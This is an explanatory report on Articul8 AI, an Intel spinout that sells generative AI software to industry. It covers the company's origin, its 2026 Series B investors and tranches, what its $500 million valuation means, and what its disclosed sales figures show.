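# Articul8 AI's Series B at a Valuation Above $500 Million

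## What is Articul8, and where did it come from?

Articul8 AI is a company in Santa Clara, California, that sells generative AI software to industrial and regulated businesses. It closed the first part of a large funding round in January 2026. On 16 June 2026, Articul8 (2026) announced that an unnamed industrial software company had completed the round at a valuation of $500 million before the new money.

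Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, is software that produces text, images or other content on request. Articul8 (pronounced "articulate") offers a version for banks, chipmakers, electric utilities and other companies that do not want their data to leave their own systems. In a January release, Articul8 (2026) estimated that its Series B would raise about $70 million in total. SiliconANGLE's *Articul8 reels in $35M+ for its AI application platform* (2026) cites TechCrunch's report that the first part raised more than $35 million.

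Articul8's software began as a project inside the chipmaker Intel, before Articul8 was a company. Much of the company's current business, including its sales pitch and one of its best-known customers, dates from that time.

### The project at Intel

Arun Subramaniyan, Articul8's founder and chief executive, started out as an aerospace engineer working on jet engines and rockets. He later ran large computing projects at Amazon before Intel hired him to build a cloud and AI software business. He also worked at General Electric, according to *Announcing our investment in Articul8* (2026), a post by Adara Ventures, the investment firm that led the first part of the 2026 round.

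In *Articul8*, Chowdhry (2025) interviewed Subramaniyan about the company's origin. His team at Intel was building a supercomputer for AI and the software customers would need to train and run large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Intel wanted to sell hardware by showing what its accelerators, chips that speed up AI calculations, could do. In late 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared, the team delivered a model built for one customer's field. The customer then asked to license the software, which Subramaniyan calls the turning point. He concluded that the software was the main attraction, wrote a business case and raised money to take the work out of Intel.

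He did not name the customer, and nobody else has publicly described the licence request. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), the management consultancy, fits the description well. The Reuters report *Intel spins out AI software firm with backing from DigitalBridge* (Nellis, 2024) traced Articul8 to work that Intel first did with BCG. Rich Lesser, BCG's global chair, said in January 2024 that the collaboration had begun nearly two years earlier, which puts its start in early 2022, early enough for a delivery that autumn.

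BCG's archive held about fifty years of reports and presentations. Its consultants searched them by keyword and then opened the documents one at a time. Nellis (2023) reported in *Intel, Boston Consulting Group team to sell AI to corporate customers* that the new system let them ask the archive questions or get a summary of a whole document. Because the archive was confidential, BCG did not want to share it, even with Intel. Intel (2023) stated that the model was trained and run entirely inside BCG's security perimeter. An Intel vice president told Reuters that Intel never saw the data.

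The later Reuters report gives a slightly different order of events, in which Intel developed the system on one of its own supercomputers, using a mix of open-source and in-house technology, and then modified it to run in BCG's data centres. The two accounts are compatible if Intel built the general system on its own machine and BCG's documents were added only to the copy in BCG's data centres, though Intel did not explicitly describe this division.

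By May 2023 Intel and BCG were planning to sell some of the technology to other companies, beginning in industries with strict data rules, such as financial services. This broadly supports Subramaniyan's account that a customer's interest turned a chip demonstration into a software product, although the 2023 announcement presents BCG as a partner in selling the technology and not simply as a buyer asking for a licence. Subramaniyan also gave Reuters a broader reason for starting the company. He said many potential customers shared BCG's reluctance to hand their data to the big cloud companies and worried about the cost once thousands of employees used the systems.

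### The spinout

Intel and DigitalBridge Group announced Articul8 on 3 January 2024 as a spinout, a new company created from part of Intel's business, with separate shareholders. DigitalBridge is an investment firm that then managed about $75 billion of data centres, cell towers and similar assets. According to Intel (2024), DigitalBridge's venture arm was the lead investor, and the other shareholders were Intel, Fin Capital, Mindset Ventures, Communitas Capital, GiantLeap Capital, GS Futures and Zain Group.

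Intel's largest contribution was probably the software. Articul8 started with intellectual property and technology that Intel staff had developed, and its chief executive had been a vice president in Intel's data centre and AI group. It also started with a working deployment at BCG, which few startups have. Intel agreed to keep working with the new company on sales.

Intel then also became a customer. Its engineers use an assistant built on Articul8's platform to troubleshoot equipment in Intel's chip factories, and Subramaniyan has said it saved thousands of engineering hours. The deployment is some evidence in the product's favor, since a chip factory is a demanding place to use such software. But Intel owns shares in Articul8 and supplied its original technology, so its business is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with a company that had no earlier tie to Articul8.

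Intel may have had two reasons for letting the business go. Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst, suggested in Futurum Group's *Intel and DigitalBridge Group Announce the Formation of Articul8* that the aim was to create demand for Intel's chips. The platform can run on other hardware, but Intel's engineers developed and tested it on Intel hardware, and large companies that adopt generative AI need a lot of computing power. (Futurum discloses that it does business with many technology companies, including those it writes about.) Reuters placed the deal among Intel's other efforts to bring outside money into its business units. Intel had already spun out Mobileye, which makes chips for cars, and was planning a share sale for its programmable chip unit.

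Intel executives would not tell Reuters what the deal was worth or whether Intel would hold a majority of the shares. They said only that Articul8 would have an independent board and that Intel would remain a shareholder. Neither of Articul8's 2026 funding releases gives the size of Intel's stake, although the January one lists Intel among the company's continuing supporters. It is also unclear whether Intel received its stake in return for cash, the technology, or both. Subramaniyan's remark that he secured funding from Intel Capital, Intel's investment arm, suggests that Intel contributed at least some cash.

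Articul8's origin at Intel affects its claims about how fast it has grown. In January 2026 the company dated its growth from its launch and described it as the work of less than two years, but by then the technology was about four years old and had had its first user for about as long. Subramaniyan himself sometimes counts from the earlier date. In October 2026, when Articul8 released Bivia, a model that makes small decisions for AI agents, he said the company had used such models internally for more than three years, according to IT Business Net's *Articul8 launches Bivia to bring domain-specific decision intelligence to enterprise AI agents* (2026). Articul8 was not yet a separate company three years before that release.

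### How much the first investors put in

Subramaniyan calls the January 2024 funding Articul8's Series A, meaning its first large sale of new shares to professional investors. Intel and DigitalBridge did not publish the amount, as Silicon UK's *Intel Spins Out AI Firm Articul8, With DigitalBridge Backing* noted at the time.

The only published figure for the investment is $40 million, and it comes from GiantLeap Capital, one of the smaller investors on Intel's list. GiantLeap's notice, as published in Fierce Network's *Companies invest in Articul8, an Intel spin-off focused on AI*, announces the firm's participation in "the $40 million investment with Intel and DigitalBridge". The version that GiantLeap Capital (2024) issued through PR Newswire, dated 5 January, is almost identical but has no figure in the same sentence. The trade journalist Persall (2024) repeated the $40 million figure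 on 8 January in *GiantLeap joins Intel and DigitalBridge in backing GenAI software company*. GiantLeap may have removed the number after sending out a first version, or added it for some outlets, but nobody has explained the difference.

*Articul8 AI Team & Investors*, a page from Premier Alts' share-dealing database, also gives $40 million, as the total from 13 investors across all rounds. This adds little support for the figure because the total leaves no room for the Series B, the list counts DigitalBridge Group and DigitalBridge Ventures as two investors, and the number could easily have come from GiantLeap's notice.

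The $40 million may have been the whole Series A. GiantLeap's wording suggests a single joint deal, with the same lead investors and in the same week as the one Subramaniyan describes, and the simplest reading is that they are the same deal. However, *Our Investment in Articul8*, by the investment firm Lightscape Partners, dates the firm's first investment in Articul8 to early 2024, and Intel's list of investors does not include Lightscape. Either Intel left some investors out or more money arrived after the announcement. If more money arrived, the Series A could have ended up larger than $40 million. Articul8 and Intel have not confirmed the figure, so it is best treated as one investor's report of the January 2024 deal.

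### Funding and sales terms

A *Series B* is a company's second large round of share sales, usually at a higher price than the first because the company has achieved more by then. A round can close in several parts, called *tranches*. Articul8's Series B had one in January 2026 and a final one in June.

The *pre-money valuation* is the value that investors and the company agree on before the new investment. The *post-money valuation* adds the new money. At $500 million pre-money, a round of about $70 million makes Articul8 worth about $570 million post-money. The trade site Enterprise AI World mistook the valuation for the amount raised in its headline on the June news, *Articul8 AI Secures $500M in Recent Funding Round*, which gives a figure about seven times too high.

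The distinction also affects how much of a company the new investors own, because their share is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation. Articul8 described its valuation of more than $500 million as five times that of the Series A, so the Series A valuation was roughly $100 million. If the round did raise $40 million, the investors bought 40% of the company if that valuation was post-money, or about 29% if it was pre-money, since the company would then have been worth $140 million after the deal. We can't tell from either percentage whether Intel held a majority, because the split of the remaining shares between Intel, Subramaniyan and the staff is not public.

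A *strategic investor* is a company that invests partly for business reasons, such as using the startup's product or reselling it. Intel is one, and so is the unnamed buyer of June 2026, which plans to build Articul8's software into its own products. Startups often use the term more loosely. Tech Hub South Florida's *Intel and DigitalBridge Launch Articul8, an Enterprise Generative AI Company* includes a launch post in which Subramaniyan thanked Fin Capital as a strategic investor. Intel's release, however, listed the firm among the "established venture investors", who mainly seek a financial return.

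Articul8 repeatedly cites two measures of sales in its announcements. *Total contract value* (TCV) is the total customers have agreed to pay over the full length of their signed contracts. *Annual recurring revenue* (ARR) is one year's worth of the subscription payments now under contract. If a turbine maker signs a three-year contract for $9 million with equal annual payments, it adds $9 million to TCV and $3 million to ARR.

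The gap grows over time. If the turbine maker leaves after the third year, its $3 million drops out of ARR, but cumulative TCV still includes the full $9 million because it counts every contract signed to date. Articul8's June figure of more than $100 million is a cumulative TCV.

ARR also differs from revenue. Revenue is what a company has earned over a period, whereas ARR projects the contracts in force on one day over a year, so a fast-growing company can report an ARR well above its revenue for the past twelve months. People sometimes confuse the two. Subramaniyan told Chowdhry that he had helped build an Amazon business that reached $1 billion in ARR, while Adara Ventures, apparently describing the same work, wrote of more than $1 billion in revenue.

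### Kinds of AI model

Articul8's case to customers and investors rests on a comparison between types of model. A *general-purpose model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is trained for a broad range of tasks, which may include drafting letters, writing code and answering questions about chemistry.

A *domain-specific model* has had further training on material from one field. Articul8 has built one for electric power. In July 2026, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2026) announced that it was working with the company on another for engineering standards, the technical rules for designing and building equipment. The hope is that such a model will correctly read a wiring diagram or a maintenance code where a general-purpose model would guess.

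An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it learns during training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. The term describes access rather than subject matter, so both general-purpose and domain-specific models can be open-weight. Meta's Llama models, for instance, are general-purpose and open-weight. A company with enough data and computing power can download such a model and train it further on its own field to make a domain-specific one, without paying for the first and most expensive stage of training.

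## Who invested in the Series B, and how did it close?

Articul8 announced its Series B in two parts. Investors led by Adara Ventures bought the first in January 2026, and an unnamed industrial software company completed the round in June. Articul8 did not disclose how much that company invested.

### The January investors

SiliconANGLE, citing TechCrunch, put the first tranche at more than $35 million, a figure that dates from 7 January. Articul8 issued its own release a day later but gave no amount for the tranche. The whole round was expected to raise $70 million, so by the reported figure a little under half of the money was still to come.

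Articul8 named three of the January investors: Adara Ventures, NXC Corporation and Aditya Birla Ventures. It also mentioned "other strategic investors" without naming them, so the public list is incomplete.

Adara led the tranche. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms with the company, and the others then buy on much the same terms. Adara started in 2005, manages more than $400 million and concentrates on early-stage companies in fields such as cybersecurity, data infrastructure, digital health, space and the energy transition. Articul8's work in energy and aerospace is close to two of these specialities, although a company worth $500 million is rather late for an early-stage investor. Adara did not disclose how much it contributed. The whole tranche would equal almost 9% of the money it manages, so the other investors probably supplied much of it.

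Adara Ventures explained its decision in a post on 8 January. It argued that many companies have tried generative AI in pilot projects but cannot yet rely on it in daily work, because most products are generic chatbots or thin layers over someone else's model. Companies with strict security rules need a system that can work with their private data, stay inside their own networks and give answers an auditor can trace. Adara thinks Articul8 has built one. It also liked the management team, which includes people from Intel, Amazon, NASA and General Electric.

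The post is good evidence of why Adara invested but much weaker evidence that the product works, because Adara repeated the accuracy figures from Articul8's own release and described no tests of its own.

Aditya Birla Ventures offered Articul8 business connections as well as money. The firm is the private capital arm of the Aditya Birla Group, an Indian conglomerate whose businesses range from metals to fashion. The firm's founder, Aryaman Vikram Birla, said in Articul8's release that he would open up the group's "global ecosystem and network" to help portfolio companies grow. That could mean introductions to managers of metals plants and other industrial sites, the kind of customers Articul8 wants. But Birla was describing what he offers every company he invests in, and the release does not mention a contract with any part of the group.

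Das and Chaliawala (2026) note in *Aditya Birla Ventures backs US startup Articul8 in AI race* that the size of this investment is also private. Lex Consult advised the investor and Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman advised Articul8, according to Bar and Bench's *Pillsbury Winthrop, Lex Consult act on Articul8 Series B fundraise*.

NXC Corporation is harder to identify, but it is most likely the South Korean holding company behind Nexon, an online game company whose shares trade in Tokyo. If so, SiliconANGLE was wrong to call it a chipmaker, and Entrepreneur India's *Aditya Birla Ventures Backs GenAI Firm Articul8 AI in Series B Tranche* was wrong to describe it as based in Japan. According to Nexon's *notice of matters relating to controlling shareholder etc* (2026), NXC held 46.9% of Nexon's votes at the end of 2025, 31.3% directly and the rest through other companies. Nexon describes the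 rest of NXC's group as investment businesses and other businesses unrelated to online games.

A company like that could plausibly buy a stake in an American software startup. SiliconANGLE may have confused NXC with NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, and Entrepreneur India may have been thinking of Nexon's Tokyo listing. But the name is the only evidence for the match, because Articul8 did not say what NXC does.

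If the match is right, NXC could easily afford the investment. Digital Today reported from NXC's consolidated accounts that group revenue rose 3.8% in 2025 to 5.18 trillion won, roughly $3.6 billion, although operating profit fell 17.4%. The group was winding down its virtual asset businesses at the time and had just added a European industrial solutions company to its accounts, which may reflect an interest in industrial technology. Articul8's release quotes Adara and Aditya Birla Ventures but includes no comment from NXC on why it invested.

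### The earlier shareholders

It is unclear whether Intel and DigitalBridge invested more money. Articul8 wrote in January of their "ongoing support", and Adara used a similar phrase. Either phrase could mean that the two companies bought new shares or only that they kept the ones they had. Articul8 did not list them among the participants in the tranche.

Lightscape Partners, which dates its first investment to early 2024, is a similar case. It invests in early-stage AI companies, and one of its founders, Jim Rowen, was chief operating officer of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Lightscape welcomed the Series B and called the new valuation a meaningful step up from its "initial investment". The word "initial" could imply a second investment, but Lightscape did not say it had made one.

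SoftBank Group, the Japanese technology investor, has since bought DigitalBridge. It announced the agreement on 29 December 2025, ten days before Articul8's release, and put the deal's enterprise value, which includes debt, at about $4.0 billion (SoftBank Group, 2025). It completed the purchase on 30 September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge* (2026). The lower figure in that headline probably excludes debt. DigitalBridge is now a SoftBank subsidiary, but its chief executive, Marc Ganzi, continues to run it separately.

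SoftBank therefore has an indirect link to Articul8, though its stake may be small. DigitalBridge mainly manages other people's money. If one of its funds holds the Articul8 shares, most of their value belongs to that fund's investors, not SoftBank.

SoftBank's purchase of DigitalBridge also connects Articul8 to a major backer of OpenAI, whose GPT-5 Articul8 uses as a comparison in its marketing. *SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge* (Baldock, 2026) reports that SoftBank has raised around $11 billion this year towards a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. There is no sign that this has affected Articul8. Baldock also reports that DigitalBridge manages about $108 billion in assets and that SoftBank was particularly interested in the data centres. A minority stake in a $500 million software company would be very small by comparison.

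### Why "oversubscribed" did not mean finished

In January, Articul8 called the round oversubscribed and said it expected the final closing in the first quarter of 2026. It announced completion on 16 June, eleven weeks after that quarter ended.

Articul8's January release described the whole round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more money than the company wanted to take. Adara, however, wrote that it had led an "oversubscribed first tranche". A reader of the release could reasonably have concluded that the second half of the money was already waiting. But if Adara's description is accurate, the extra demand was for shares the company had already sold by January, and is little evidence of how many investors wanted the rest.

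Even the broader claim would be consistent with the later date, because Articul8 said in January that it was "selectively" choosing long-term partners for the last part of the round, so it was not promising to accept the first investors to offer money. The company has not publicly explained the delay. It did not say when the final investor signed or paid, so the round may have closed some time before the June announcement.

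In January Articul8 expected "additional long-term partners" to join the final closing, but in June it described only one investor. Others may have joined without being mentioned, as some evidently did in January.

Articul8 has not published the size of the final tranche or confirmed the round's total, and its June release omits the $70 million estimate. If the round reached $70 million and the first tranche was slightly above $35 million, the final tranche brought in slightly less than $35 million. This calculation relies on a company forecast and a press report, either of which could be off by several million dollars.

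Articul8 also did not disclose what rights came with the new shares. Investors in startups often negotiate a seat on the board, or the right to be repaid before other shareholders if someone buys the company. An investor that competes with Articul8's other customers might also want a say in whom Articul8 sells to. It is not known whether the June investor got any of these rights.

### The June partner

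Articul8 described the June investor only as a "global industrial software leader" with thousands of customers in industries that depend on expensive equipment. The deal had two parts. The company bought shares, and it chose Articul8's platform as the main generative AI component of three kinds of software that it is developing:

- **Asset lifecycle management** keeps track of equipment such as pumps and turbines from design to retirement.
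- **Engineering simulation** predicts how a design will behave before anyone builds it.
- **Industrial operations** software helps staff run a plant from day to day.

When a pump at a refinery keeps failing, the information needed to find out why may be spread across engineering drawings, sensor readings, work orders and years of maintenance records. The partner's software already handles such records for its customers. With Articul8's models built in, an engineer could ask about the pump in ordinary language and get an answer that draws on all of them.

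The arrangement could help Articul8 reach many more companies than its own sales staff could. Selling AI to a utility or a manufacturer is slow because the buyer has to approve a new supplier and connect the software to its systems. The partner has already done much of that work with its customers. Articul8 expects the deal to add at least $10 million to its annual recurring revenue.

Articul8 said the partner chose it after comparing it with general-purpose models and other enterprise AI platforms. Subramaniyan said Articul8 won on accuracy, repeatability (giving the same answer to the same question), security and total cost. The company also said its benchmark results contributed to the decision.

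If that account is correct, the deal is a more convincing endorsement than Adara's. An industrial software company knows this kind of data well, and it would risk its reputation with customers if the AI in its products gave bad answers. The deal may also be better evidence of demand than the business Articul8 gets from Intel, its former parent.

But the account comes entirely from Articul8. The June release contains no statement from the partner, and Articul8 did not name the losing platforms or publish their scores. Because the partner is anonymous, outsiders cannot ask how it ran the evaluation, or check whether it was already a customer or had another tie to Articul8. The partner is also now a shareholder, so it benefits if others think highly of Articul8.

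As of early December 2026, no later announcement appears to have named the partner. The release's description is too general to identify it, since more than one large software vendor works in all three areas.

Articul8 also did not say how long the agreement lasts, whether the partner has promised a minimum payment, or whether either side can make similar deals with competitors. It called its platform the "core" engine, which leaves open whether the partner uses other companies' models too. It described the partner's software as "next-generation," which suggests that at least some of the products were not yet on sale in June. Until someone names the partner, outsiders cannot tell whether those products have reached customers.

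### What the money is for

In January, Articul8 said it planned to use the money for global expansion, further work on its reasoning technology (the software that selects the models and tools for a task) and support for customers in North America, Europe, Asia and Latin America. In June, it listed sales expansion in North America, Europe, Japan and Latin America, along with more domain-specific models. Adara's post also mentioned work on getting AI agents from different systems to cooperate.

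The clearest change is from Asia in general to Japan, where Articul8 already had business. Lightscape names Itochu Techno-Solutions, a Japanese IT services company, as an Articul8 customer. India is missing from the June list, even though Aditya Birla Ventures had offered access to one of the country's largest business groups. The difference may only be in wording, and Articul8 could still sell in India.

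Articul8 has not said how it will divide the money between sales and product development, which carry different risks. Opening sales offices abroad mostly depends on finding customers for an existing product, whereas a new domain-specific model needs data from its field and experts to check the results before Articul8 can sell it.

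## What does the $500 million valuation measure, and do sales support it?

The $500 million figure is the price of one new share multiplied by the number of shares Articul8 had before the round. Nobody has paid or offered that amount for the whole company. If the round reached its target, the Series B investors paid about $70 million. The valuation is calculated as if every older share were worth as much as the ones they bought.

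At the post-money valuation of about $570 million, the Series B investors' $70 million bought about 12.3% of the company. If $500 million had been the post-money figure, the same investment would have bought 14%, and the company would have been valued at $430 million before the round.

Articul8's announcements seem to differ on whether the $500 million valuation includes the new funding. In January, Articul8 wrote that the Series B would raise about $70 million, "bringing Articul8's valuation to over $500M". That sounds like a post-money valuation, since it describes the company's value after the raise. An Indian news article carried by Magzter similarly reported that the startup claimed to have reached the figure "with this funding round". Articul8 called the $500 million a pre-money valuation in June and again in its October release.

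The simplest explanation is that both statements describe the same price. A post-money valuation of $570 million is "over $500M", so the January wording was accurate but vague. The June figure may instead value the company just before the final tranche, when it had already received the January money. In that case, the post-money valuation is nearer $535 million, and the Series B investors own about 13% if they all paid the same price. But a pre-money valuation normally refers to the company before the whole round, so $570 million is the better estimate.

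The post-money valuation depends on a total that Articul8 has not confirmed. Gunderson Dettmer's *Adara Ventures Leads Articul8 $70 Million Series B*, a notice from the law firm that represented the lead investor, describes a $70 million financing. But the notice names the same investors and plans as the January release, so the firm may have repeated the release's forecast. The exact total matters little. If the round raised $60 million instead, the post-money valuation would be $560 million and the new investors' share 10.7%.

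None of these readings supports the jobs site Simplify's claim that Articul8 has a "unicorn valuation", meaning $1 billion or more.

### The five-fold rise

In January Articul8 said its valuation had risen five-fold since the Series A. Whether the value of early shareholders' shares also rose five-fold depends on which valuations the company compared.

Suppose Articul8 had 10 million shares after the Series A and the last of them sold for $10, giving it a post-money valuation of $100 million. Two years later, the company still has 10 million shares and investors agree to pay $50 a share, so its pre-money valuation is $500 million. It then sells 1.4 million new shares for $70 million, making its post-money valuation $570 million.

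The share price is now five times what it was, and the new pre-money valuation is five times the old post-money valuation. Both valuations cover the same 10 million shares, so only the price has changed. The new post-money valuation is 5.7 times the old one, but it includes the $70 million the new investors just put in, which did not raise the value of existing shares.

Articul8 did not say whether the Series A valuation was pre-money or post-money. If it was pre-money, adding the $40 million that GiantLeap reported brings it to $140 million, and the share price rose only about 3.6 times when the valuation reached $500 million. If the Series A valuation was post-money and the January comparison used a new post-money valuation of $500 million, the share price rose about 4.3 times.

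Any shares that Articul8 created between the two rounds would reduce these figures. Startups often set aside new shares for staff before a funding round, and the pre-money valuation usually includes them. If Articul8 had added a million shares in the example above, a $500 million pre-money valuation would equal about $45 a share instead of $50.

A five-fold rise in two years is still a very good return, equal to more than doubling the money each year. But most of it is on paper, because the early investors can't easily sell their shares until Articul8 goes public or another company buys it.

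### Why the whole company may be worth less

Startups usually sell investors *preferred shares*, which carry rights that the *common shares* held by founders and staff do not. The most common of these rights is a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid first if someone buys the company. One would be normal in a Series B, although Articul8's terms are private.

Suppose the Series B investors have a standard liquidation preference and another company buys Articul8 for $200 million. Their 12.3% of the shares would entitle them to about $25 million if the proceeds were split by ownership. They could instead take back their $70 million, leaving $130 million for everyone else. They would do better by giving up the preference and taking their percentage only if the price were above $570 million.

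A Series B share is worth more than a common share because it loses less if the company does badly. The headline valuation is calculated as if every share had the same protection.

*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020) modeled the fair value of 135 American unicorns, using the rights attached to each class of shares in the companies' legal filings. The companies' reported post-money valuations were on average 48% higher than the model's estimates. By those estimates, 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion.

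One of their examples is the payments company Square, which sold preferred shares in 2014 at $15.46 each, for a valuation of about $6 billion. Square guaranteed the buyers extra shares if it later listed on the stock market at too low a price. When it listed in 2015 at $9 a share, they received those extra shares at the other shareholders' expense. The $6 billion valuation was calculated as if all of Square's shares carried the same guarantee.

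As an illustration, if Articul8's valuation were too high by the same 48%, its fair value would be about $385 million. But Gornall and Strebulaev studied larger companies, some of which had given their latest investors unusually strong protections, and the amount of overvaluation depends on those terms. It could be much smaller at Articul8 if the investors have only a simple preference and the company has a good chance of being sold for well above $570 million.

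Another problem is that only a few investors set the price, for about an eighth of the company. People who thought it too expensive could stay away, whereas on a stock exchange sceptics can push the price down by selling. However, a company that wanted control of Articul8's technology might pay more per share than an investor buying a minority stake. The $500 million is best read as the value implied by what a few informed buyers would pay for a small, probably protected stake.

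### What Articul8 has said about sales

Articul8 is a private company and has not published accounts. Outsiders have only a few figures, which measure different things.

| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Revenue has "crossed eight figures", so at least $10 million | Subramaniyan, interviewed by Chowdhry |
| January 2026 | TCV above $90 million, more than three times "2024 levels" | Articul8 |
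| January 2026 | 29 customers, and $57 million of revenue expected in 2026 | SiliconANGLE |
| June 2026 | Cumulative TCV above $100 million, and at least $10 million of extra ARR expected from the new partner | Articul8 |

The November figure is the vaguest. Subramaniyan declined to give an exact number, and he did not say whether he meant revenue over a year or since the company's launch.

The TCV figures suggest sales grew quickly in 2025. If TCV was more than $90 million in January and had more than tripled, it was probably around $30 million at the end of 2024. Articul8 would then have signed roughly $60 million of contracts in a year, or about $5 million a month.

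Growth appears to have slowed after that. The total rose from "over $90 million" in January to "more than $100 million" in June, or about $2 million a month at face value. But both figures are lower bounds, so the real increase could be noticeably larger or smaller. The June total also seems to leave out the new partner's contract, because Articul8 described the expected ARR as "building on" that total. Three years of payments at $10 million a year would add $30 million. Articul8 repeated the June total in its October release without giving a newer one.

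By January, the 29 customers had signed contracts worth an average of about $3 million each. That is a lot for a software company two years after launch, and it fits Articul8's claim to serve several of the 100 largest American companies. With contracts this large, losing one or two big customers could hurt the company. Articul8 has not said how much of its business comes from its largest customers.

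### Is $57 million a reasonable forecast?

SiliconANGLE wrote that Articul8 "expects to generate $57 million in revenue this year". Taken literally, that is a forecast of 2026 revenue, not ARR. Articul8 did not give the number in its January or June release, so there is no company wording to check it against.

On this forecast, investors valued Articul8 at 8.8 times its 2026 revenue before the new money and 10 times after it. The first multiple is arguably the better guide to how they valued the business, since the post-money valuation includes $70 million of new cash. If Articul8 missed its target and had revenue of $40 million, the multiples would be 12.5 and about 14. If revenue in 2025 was only a little above $10 million, investors valued the company at close to 50 times that year's sales, and most of the valuation depended on future growth.

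The TCV figures allow a rough test of the forecast, but the result depends on the average contract length, which Articul8 has not published. For $90 million of contracts to produce $57 million in 2026, they would have to last about 19 months on average and all run throughout the year.

Large companies often sign longer contracts. If the average contract lasts three years, $90 million of TCV brings in about $30 million a year, and Articul8 would need another $27 million from new business in 2026. If new customers sign at a steady pace through the year, their contracts will bring in, on average, only half a year's revenue by December. Articul8 would therefore need to sign contracts worth about $54 million a year, or $162 million over their three-year terms, which is far more than the increase it reported by June.

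The forecast is much easier to reach if the contracts run two years. Existing contracts would bring in about $45 million, and the remaining $12 million would require about $48 million of new TCV over the year. Articul8 reported an increase of about $10 million by June, and the new partner may have added another $20 million or more, which would put the company roughly on track.

The calculation makes the valuation look better supported by sales than it is, because some of the $90 million was for work Articul8 had already done and been paid for. But TCV may leave out customers who pay by use, which would have the opposite effect. Bivia, the decision model released in October, costs less than $5 per million decisions, according to a CNBC summary on Simplify. At that price Articul8 would have to sell at least 200 billion decisions to earn $1 million, so Bivia is unlikely to add much revenue in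 2026.

The numbers would fit better if the $57 million were a target for ARR at the end of the year, because ARR counts a contract signed in December at its full annual value. If its contracts run three years, Articul8 would need $27 million of new annual payments by December, and the June partner alone might supply $10 million or more of that. Reporters sometimes write "revenue" when a startup has given them an ARR figure. There is no direct evidence that this happened here, so this report keeps SiliconANGLE's wording, but actual revenue in 2026 could be well below $57 million, which would change the multiples.

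The January forecast may also have already included the June partner's $10 million. Articul8 was in talks with "additional long-term partners" at the time and may have expected one of them to become a customer. If so, adding the $10 million to the forecast would count it twice.

Even if Articul8 meets the forecast, its revenue would not show whether it is profitable. Training models is expensive, and neither of its funding releases mentions a profit or a loss. Customers may pay some of the running costs, since many use the software on their own machines or in their own cloud accounts.

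### Customers with other ties to Articul8

Several of Articul8's best-known customers also have other ties to it. Intel is a shareholder and supplied the original technology. Subramaniyan told Chowdhry that Intel's chip factories were one of the most impactful deployments Articul8 could discuss publicly. Articul8 says the June partner became an investor and a customer in the same deal.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, is both a customer and a supplier of Articul8. SiliconANGLE lists it among the 29 customers. According to AWS's *Articul8 AI bridges the industrial expertise gap*, Articul8 trains its models on SageMaker HyperPod, an AWS service for large training jobs across many machines. Articul8 also sells its software through the AWS online marketplace. AWS is not among the investors Articul8 has named.

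These ties can be a good sign. Intel's staff built the first version of the platform, so Intel knew its weaknesses better than any outside buyer could. Intel still chose to use the platform in factories where stopped equipment can cost millions of dollars. AWS has many engineers who could build something similar. The June partner, by Articul8's account, compared several products before picking one. A company that buys shares after testing the software is probably better informed than a financial investor who has seen only a presentation and a spreadsheet.

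Large companies also commonly invest in suppliers they depend on. If the June partner builds its next products around Articul8's software, it has good reason to make sure Articul8 has enough money to survive. Owning shares also lets the partner benefit if its own customers help make the software valuable.

A shareholder has a reason to buy from Articul8 that other customers lack. Its payments raise Articul8's revenue, and higher revenue can support a higher valuation for the shareholder's stake.

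By a rough calculation, the June partner would lose money if it bought software it did not want just to lift the share price. At 8.8 times revenue, an extra $10 million a year of sales would support about $88 million of valuation. If the partner supplied all of the final tranche, roughly $35 million, it owns about 6% of Articul8. Its share of the $88 million would be a little over $5 million, about half of what it would pay for the software in a single year.

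Whether Intel would gain on paper by spending more depends on its stake, which is not public. At the same multiple, a shareholder with more than about 11% would gain more than a dollar on paper for each extra dollar it spent per year. Intel might own that much. But the gain would be hard to turn into cash, and Intel would have to keep spending every year to preserve it. Its managers also have a simpler reason to use the software if it really has saved thousands of engineering hours.

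A more likely problem is that the parties negotiated the share price and the software contract together. The June partner might have accepted a higher share price in return for cheaper software, or promised more business in return for cheaper shares. Either trade would make one of the two numbers less reliable. The valuation has some outside support, because the January investors had agreed to buy shares at a valuation of about $500 million or more five months before Articul8 announced the partnership. The $10 million of expected ARR has no similar outside check.

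Articul8 and AWS may be paying each other. The amounts are not public, but if, for example, Articul8 paid AWS $5 million for computing and AWS paid Articul8 $2 million for software, Articul8 could report the $2 million as revenue even though it paid out more than it received. This is legitimate if both companies need what they buy, but the $2 million would be weaker evidence of demand than the same amount from a company that sells nothing to Articul8.

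Some of Articul8's customers have no known stake in it. Lightscape Partners lists the asset manager Franklin Templeton and the consultancy Accenture alongside Intel, AWS and Itochu Techno-Solutions. In its October release, Articul8 named Hitachi Energy, which makes power grid equipment, and Megazone, a South Korean cloud services company, among others. Accenture, Itochu Techno-Solutions and Megazone all provide technology services to other businesses, so they may be buying partly to resell or to use in client projects. BCG, the first known user of Articul8's technology, is on neither list but may still use it.

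Hitachi Energy and Franklin Templeton are the most useful customers for judging demand, because each operates in an industry Articul8 is trying to reach and neither is known to own Articul8 shares. Articul8 has not said how much either pays.

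## What does Articul8 sell, and how does it work?

Articul8 sells a software platform that answers questions about a company's own equipment and records. It also sells more than two dozen domain-specific models that help produce the answers, in fields such as energy, chipmaking, supply chains and finance. Customers can buy the software through the AWS, Microsoft, Google and Databricks marketplaces. A simplified version called A8 Essential lets staff build applications without writing code.

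The platform's main parts are Data Perception, ModelMesh and AgentMesh. Articul8 has described what each part does but has published little about how it works.

### One question, from start to finish

An engineer might ask why the refinery pump has broken down three times this year. Articul8's software does much of the work before anyone asks. *Data Perception* connects to the refinery's existing systems, and Articul8 says it works with more than 25 such systems. They include the control systems that staff use to run equipment, the databases that store years of sensor readings, and the software that tracks purchases and repairs. Data Perception also reads engineering drawings, tables and images.

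The software builds a *knowledge graph* from this material, a map of things and the connections between them. The pump would be one point on the map, linked to its bearings, the company that supplied them, the work order for each repair and the drawing of the pipes around it. A keyword search for the pump's serial number would miss a report that mentions only a bad batch of bearings, but the graph could lead from the pump to its bearings and then to that report.

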